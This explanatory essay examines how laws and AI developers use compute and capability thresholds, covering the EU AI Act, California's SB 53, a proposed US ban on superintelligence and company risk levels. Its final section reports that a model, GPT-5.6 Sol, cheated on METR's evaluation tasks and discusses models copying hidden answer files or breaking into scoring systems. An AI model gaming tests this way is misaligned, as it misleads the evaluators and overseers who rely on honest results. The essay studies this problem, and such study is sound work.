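Lists of uses are least helpful for a model that was not built for a particular use. The same language model can write poems, screen job applicants and look for weaknesses in software, and its developer may not know which of these tasks customers will give it. The EU regulates such general-purpose models in a separate chapter of the Act. To identify the most powerful ones, lawmakers have used measures such as the computing power that went into training.

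## Compute and capability thresholds for advanced AI

Lawmakers can regulate the most powerful AI models without deciding how intelligent they are. They can set a threshold for the amount of computing used in training, or name a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers know roughly how much computing they will use before they start training. Dangerous abilities are closer to what people fear, but testing a finished model for them takes much more work.

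*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take more than 300 years to reach it, and ten thousand such chips would take about twelve days.

### A number backed by a list

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models have "systemic risk". They must test the model for dangers, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A model is classed as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Officials would find that definition hard to apply by itself, so Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It may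 argue that its model is an exception, for example by submitting test results showing that training went badly and the model is far less capable than its rivals.

The Commission can also designate a model whose training took less compute. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for this decision:

- the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model
- the size or quality of the training data
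- the training compute
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on capability tests, including how well the model learns new tasks and acts on its own
- its reach among businesses, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end users

Like Gaut's cluster account of art, the annex does not weight its criteria or require a minimum number of them. The Commission judges each combination.

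Exceeding 10²⁵ operations is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for systemic risk. The threshold mainly determines who has to justify a model's classification. A company whose model exceeds it must persuade the Commission that the model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class, while the Commission must justify including a model that falls below it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a threshold ten times higher. A general-purpose model is a "frontier model" if and only if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of frontier models must publish safety information when they release one and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Companies can easily tell in advance whether the law applies to them. But the law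 does not cover a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations, however dangerous it turns out to be, because no official can add it to the class.

### What compute misses

The main objection to compute thresholds is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If better methods halve the required compute each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today will take a tenth of that in a little over three years.

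The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and reported results close to those of leading American models. Engineers often estimate training compute as six operations for each parameter in use, multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. This gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold.

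Training compute also leaves out what happens afterwards, such as the change of software that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

As methods improve, lawmakers have to raise a fixed compute threshold if they want it to cover only the most advanced models, because ordinary models will eventually exceed 10²⁵ operations. They have to lower it if they are worried about a particular danger, such as help with a pathogen, because smaller models will become able to provide that help. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities changes as the most advanced models improve, so it suits the first aim better.

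Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the number is only used to select models for a closer look. An airport metal detector similarly selects people for a search without defining "weapon", and someone who sets it off with a belt buckle isn't punished. A false alarm under the EU's rule means some tests and paperwork for the company, which is a modest burden for anyone who can afford 10²⁵ operations.

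This is a good answer for models that the threshold wrongly includes, but a law also needs a way to cover models that the threshold misses. The EU has one in Annex XIII. SB 53 has none, although California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year from 2027, and the legislature can then change them.

### A bill to ban superintelligence

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538), which uses both a compute threshold and a description of forbidden abilities. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Senate and House versions both lapse if they don't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, but Casar wants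 the next Congress to take up at least part of the bill. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports a British bill with a similar aim.

The Standard reports that the House bill generally defines an advanced AI system as one whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations. The bill would halt development of such systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would then have to submit plans before developing these systems and get approval before releasing them.

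An earlier bill from Senator Josh Hawley, S. 2938, also relies on compute. Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes a programme in which the Department of Energy would test the most powerful models for dangerous behaviour, with fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that do not comply.

| Law or bill | Training compute | What happens above the threshold | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
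| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | A presumption of systemic risk, which the company can contest | The European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Duties to publish and report | The state legislature |
| S. 2938 | More than 10²⁶ | Federal testing | The Secretary of Energy, if Congress approves, according to CongressDocket |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | At least 10²⁵ | A pause, then federal approval | The secretary of the new department, every year |

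The EU and the two sponsors use the same number for different purposes. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not already public. A company that discovered a safety flaw in a model it had already released might therefore be unable to fix it with further training. The threshold itself triggers the ban on further work, so the argument that a threshold only selects systems for scrutiny does not apply here.

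#### Two ways to be superintelligent

The permanent ban depends on the definition of superintelligence. The sponsors' press release of 23 September, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines it as AI that surpasses people's mental performance and abilities in most domains, or that is powerful enough to "destroy or disempower humanity". Overthrowing the federal government counts as an example of the second condition. Either condition is sufficient, and neither mentions compute.

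The definition was wider three weeks earlier. Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, released with the first announcement, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is much closer to definitions of AGI, such as Hendrycks and colleagues', than to what researchers usually mean by superintelligence. An exact digital copy of an ordinary person's mind would have been illegal under the September 3 wording because it matches human performance, but it is probably legal under the later wording because it doesn't exceed that performance.

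Other cases show where each part of the later definition fails.

| System | Exceeds humans in most domains? | Could destroy or disempower humanity? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of separate job programs joined by a switchboard | Yes, if jobs count as domains | Probably not | Illegal, though it can't learn anything new |
| A million fast copies of an ordinary mind, working together | No single copy does | Perhaps | Depends on whether the copies count as one system |
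| A model that is superhuman only at designing pathogens | No | Perhaps | Depends on a forecast of what it could do |
| A modest AI system with control of a nuclear arsenal | No | Yes | Illegal because of what it controls |
| GPT-6 Astra | Depends on which humans and domains | Nobody has shown that it could | Disputed |

The first part, like OpenAI's formula for AGI, doesn't specify which humans to compare against or which domains count. Current language models can correctly answer more questions about chemistry, law and history than most adults can, so they might already be illegal if the standard is the average person, but might not be if it is the best specialists.

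The second part is closer to the danger that worries the sponsors, but nobody can test it directly. Evaluators would have to infer from smaller experiments whether a system could overthrow a government, and the answer would depend partly on what other people let it control. The threshold is also very high. A model that could help kill ten million people but not destroy or disempower humanity meets neither part of the definition.

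#### Precursors

The sponsors address such models with a further list of six characteristics, and the bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first characteristic on the list is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

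This is a cluster account in which any one item on the list is enough, and it covers far more systems than the definition of superintelligence does. A poker program deceives humans when it bluffs, and any program that installs its own updates modifies its own functions. A court could exclude these cases by reading "could lead to" superintelligence as an additional requirement for each item. But prosecutors and defendants would then have to argue about how likely one ability is to lead to another, which researchers themselves dispute.

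Reason argues that the list already covers today's leading models. The sponsors wrote in their press release that AI models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by the sponsors' own account, companies have already built systems with two of the forbidden characteristics. This is consistent with Casar's statement that the bill would not pause all AI, but a ban that already covers the leading models is much more than a precaution against future ones.

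METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of an earlier period, mostly because of AI's use in research. Reason concedes that people could argue over whether doubling is "greatly" accelerating, but thinks "automate" needs no such adverb. However, "automate" does need an amount, because a program that finds spelling mistakes in a research paper automates part of AI research, and nobody wants to ban such programs. The sponsors could avoid this ambiguity by specifying the share of the work that a system must do without human help.

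Casar said the bill is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Reason notes that the bill uses the term only once and does not define it. In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" on recursive self-improvement alone. That would remove the problem with poker programs, but the drafters would still have to decide how much human input makes an improvement no longer self-improvement.

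#### Why prison changes the standard

People who recklessly break certain provisions of the bill could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution.

A vague definition does more harm in a law with such penalties than in one that requires paperwork. A company unsure whether its model has systemic risk can notify the Commission with little consequence if it is wrong, but an engineer who can't tell whether her model can "greatly accelerate" research may have to choose between giving up legal work and risking prison. Vagueness also gives prosecutors more freedom to choose whom to charge. Marcus, who objected to the proposal the day it was first announced, feared that it would "leave room for authoritarians to play games with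 the rules".

American courts accept less vagueness in criminal laws than in civil ones. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down as too vague part of a law that lengthened prison sentences for people with past convictions for crimes involving a "serious potential risk of physical injury". A standard based on what "could lead to" superintelligence is hardly more precise, and people have far less experience of judging it. The comparison is imperfect, because the justices objected partly to having to imagine a typical version of each crime.

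Requiring recklessness usually protects people who break a law by accident, because a reckless person must consciously ignore a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The protection is weaker here because almost everyone who builds frontier models knows that the next one may be better at research or hacking. The vaguer the forbidden characteristic, the easier it is to claim that developers knew their system might have it.

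Supporters reply that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that it may be too late to act once someone can prove a system is superintelligent. Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* attributes both points to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Both are sound, but they support letting experts decide whether a model falls under the ban before anyone commits a crime. The new department could examine a model and order its developer to stop, and the criminal penalty could apply only to people who disobey the order. The definition could then remain somewhat vague without sending anyone to prison for misjudging whether it applied.

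In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) says he thinks a permanent ban is too broad and "naive about the complexities in benchmarking". He prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre, under which developers could build systems with more combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only after showing an independent authority, with high assurance, that they can control them. This rule would not require a definition of superintelligence, because approval would depend on the developer's evidence of control. The authority would still need to know which systems are advanced enough to require that evidence, and it could use a compute threshold as a first test.

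### Developers' own capability levels

AI companies face a similar problem when they decide how carefully to handle a new model. Several have published capability thresholds for particular dangers, with safeguards that apply once a model reaches them. Reaching a threshold is sufficient for the safeguards to apply but not necessary, because a company can add protection earlier. It is also not meant as a condition for any kind of intelligence.

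OpenAI's levels are in its Preparedness Framework. In the version of April 2025, a model could reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in either of two ways:

- With tools but no human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets.

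Models at the High level need safeguards before release, and those at the Critical level also need them during development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level. It assigned Astra that level on 1 September and began the release two days later, limiting full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Companies and critics were soon arguing about whether Astra was AGI, but OpenAI did not need them to agree on that before deciding how to protect the model.

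OpenAI's August statement also shows that a company can set different standards of proof. It can require safeguards only after tests show that a model has reached a level, or as soon as tests fail to rule that out. The second standard is safer when testers may have overlooked an ability. But under that standard, outsiders who hear that a company is treating a model as Critical can't tell whether the company has seen the dangerous ability or merely failed to rule it out.

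Anthropic distinguishes two levels of danger from chemical and biological weapons. The lower, CB-1, covers significant help for people with basic technical training who want to make known kinds of weapons. The higher, CB-2, covers help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

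These two statements are compatible, because the help might be with known weapons. But a weapon's novelty is an imperfect guide to its danger. Someone who recreated smallpox, an old disease, could cause a catastrophe, while a new variant of a mild virus might harm hardly anyone. Anthropic's requirement of extreme damage excludes the mild virus, but smallpox would also be excluded, despite its danger, if "novel" means that the weapon itself must be new. If "novel" only means that the damage must exceed anything in the past, evaluators have to predict the course of an epidemic as well as what the model can do.

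The evidence for both companies' levels is indirect. Evaluators can ask a model to attack a simulated network or look for flaws in real software. For biology, they can question the model as an attacker would, have specialists judge its answers, or compare how people perform with and without it. None of these tests shows what a determined group could do over several months, so someone has to judge whether the results mean the model has reached a given level.

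The company developing a model is mainly responsible for assigning its capability level. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes a recommendation and the leadership decides. Outside testers may contribute evidence, but they do not assign the level. The company knows its model best, but it also loses money if a high level delays a release. California's SB 53 reduces this problem a little. A large developer must publish the thresholds it uses for catastrophic risks and explain how it assesses them, and the state can penalise it for not following its own plan. The law therefore combines both methods, using compute to select models and thresholds defined by each developer to determine what happens next.

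### When a model cheats

One candidate for a numerical capability threshold is the *50 per cent time horizon*, which METR uses to compare how well models work on their own. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has a model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the results to find the task length, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

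In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that preceded Astra. Sol cheated in some runs, and the result depended on how METR treated those runs.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Sol's 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | About 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Its tasks are too short to measure horizons above about 16 hours reliably, so the two higher figures would be doubtful even if Sol had never cheated. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, roughly the recent pace, that difference equals a year and a half of progress.

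Suppose a model attempts a 40-hour task ten times. It completes the task in three runs, fails in three, and gets full marks in the other four by finding a file that contains the expected answers. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the evaluators discard those four runs, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. The model's horizon is therefore below, at or above 40 hours depending on how cheating is scored, even though everyone agrees about what happened in each run.

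Each way of scoring cheating makes sense for some purpose. An employer who needs working software should count it as failure, because a program that passes the tests without working is useless. Discarding the runs can make a model look better than it is, because it may cheat most often when it can't do the task honestly. Counting cheating as success overstates the model's ability to do the work, but it might be reasonable if the tasks rewarded only the result and the model broke no instruction.

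Evaluators have to decide which runs involve cheating before they choose how to treat them. Copying the answers from a hidden file is a clear case. But suppose the task is to make a program run faster, and the model saves the result of an earlier run and returns that. Programmers often do this legitimately. Whether it is a clever solution or a cheat depends on what the person who set the task wanted, which the instructions may not specify.

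Suppose a law required special safeguards for any model with a horizon above 40 hours, about one working week. Sol would be exempt if cheating counted as failure and covered under either of the other treatments. Lawmakers could specify that cheating always counts as failure, which would make results easier to compare. But a model that broke into the scoring system would then score lower than one that worked honestly, and the behaviour that made it dangerous could exempt it from the safeguards.
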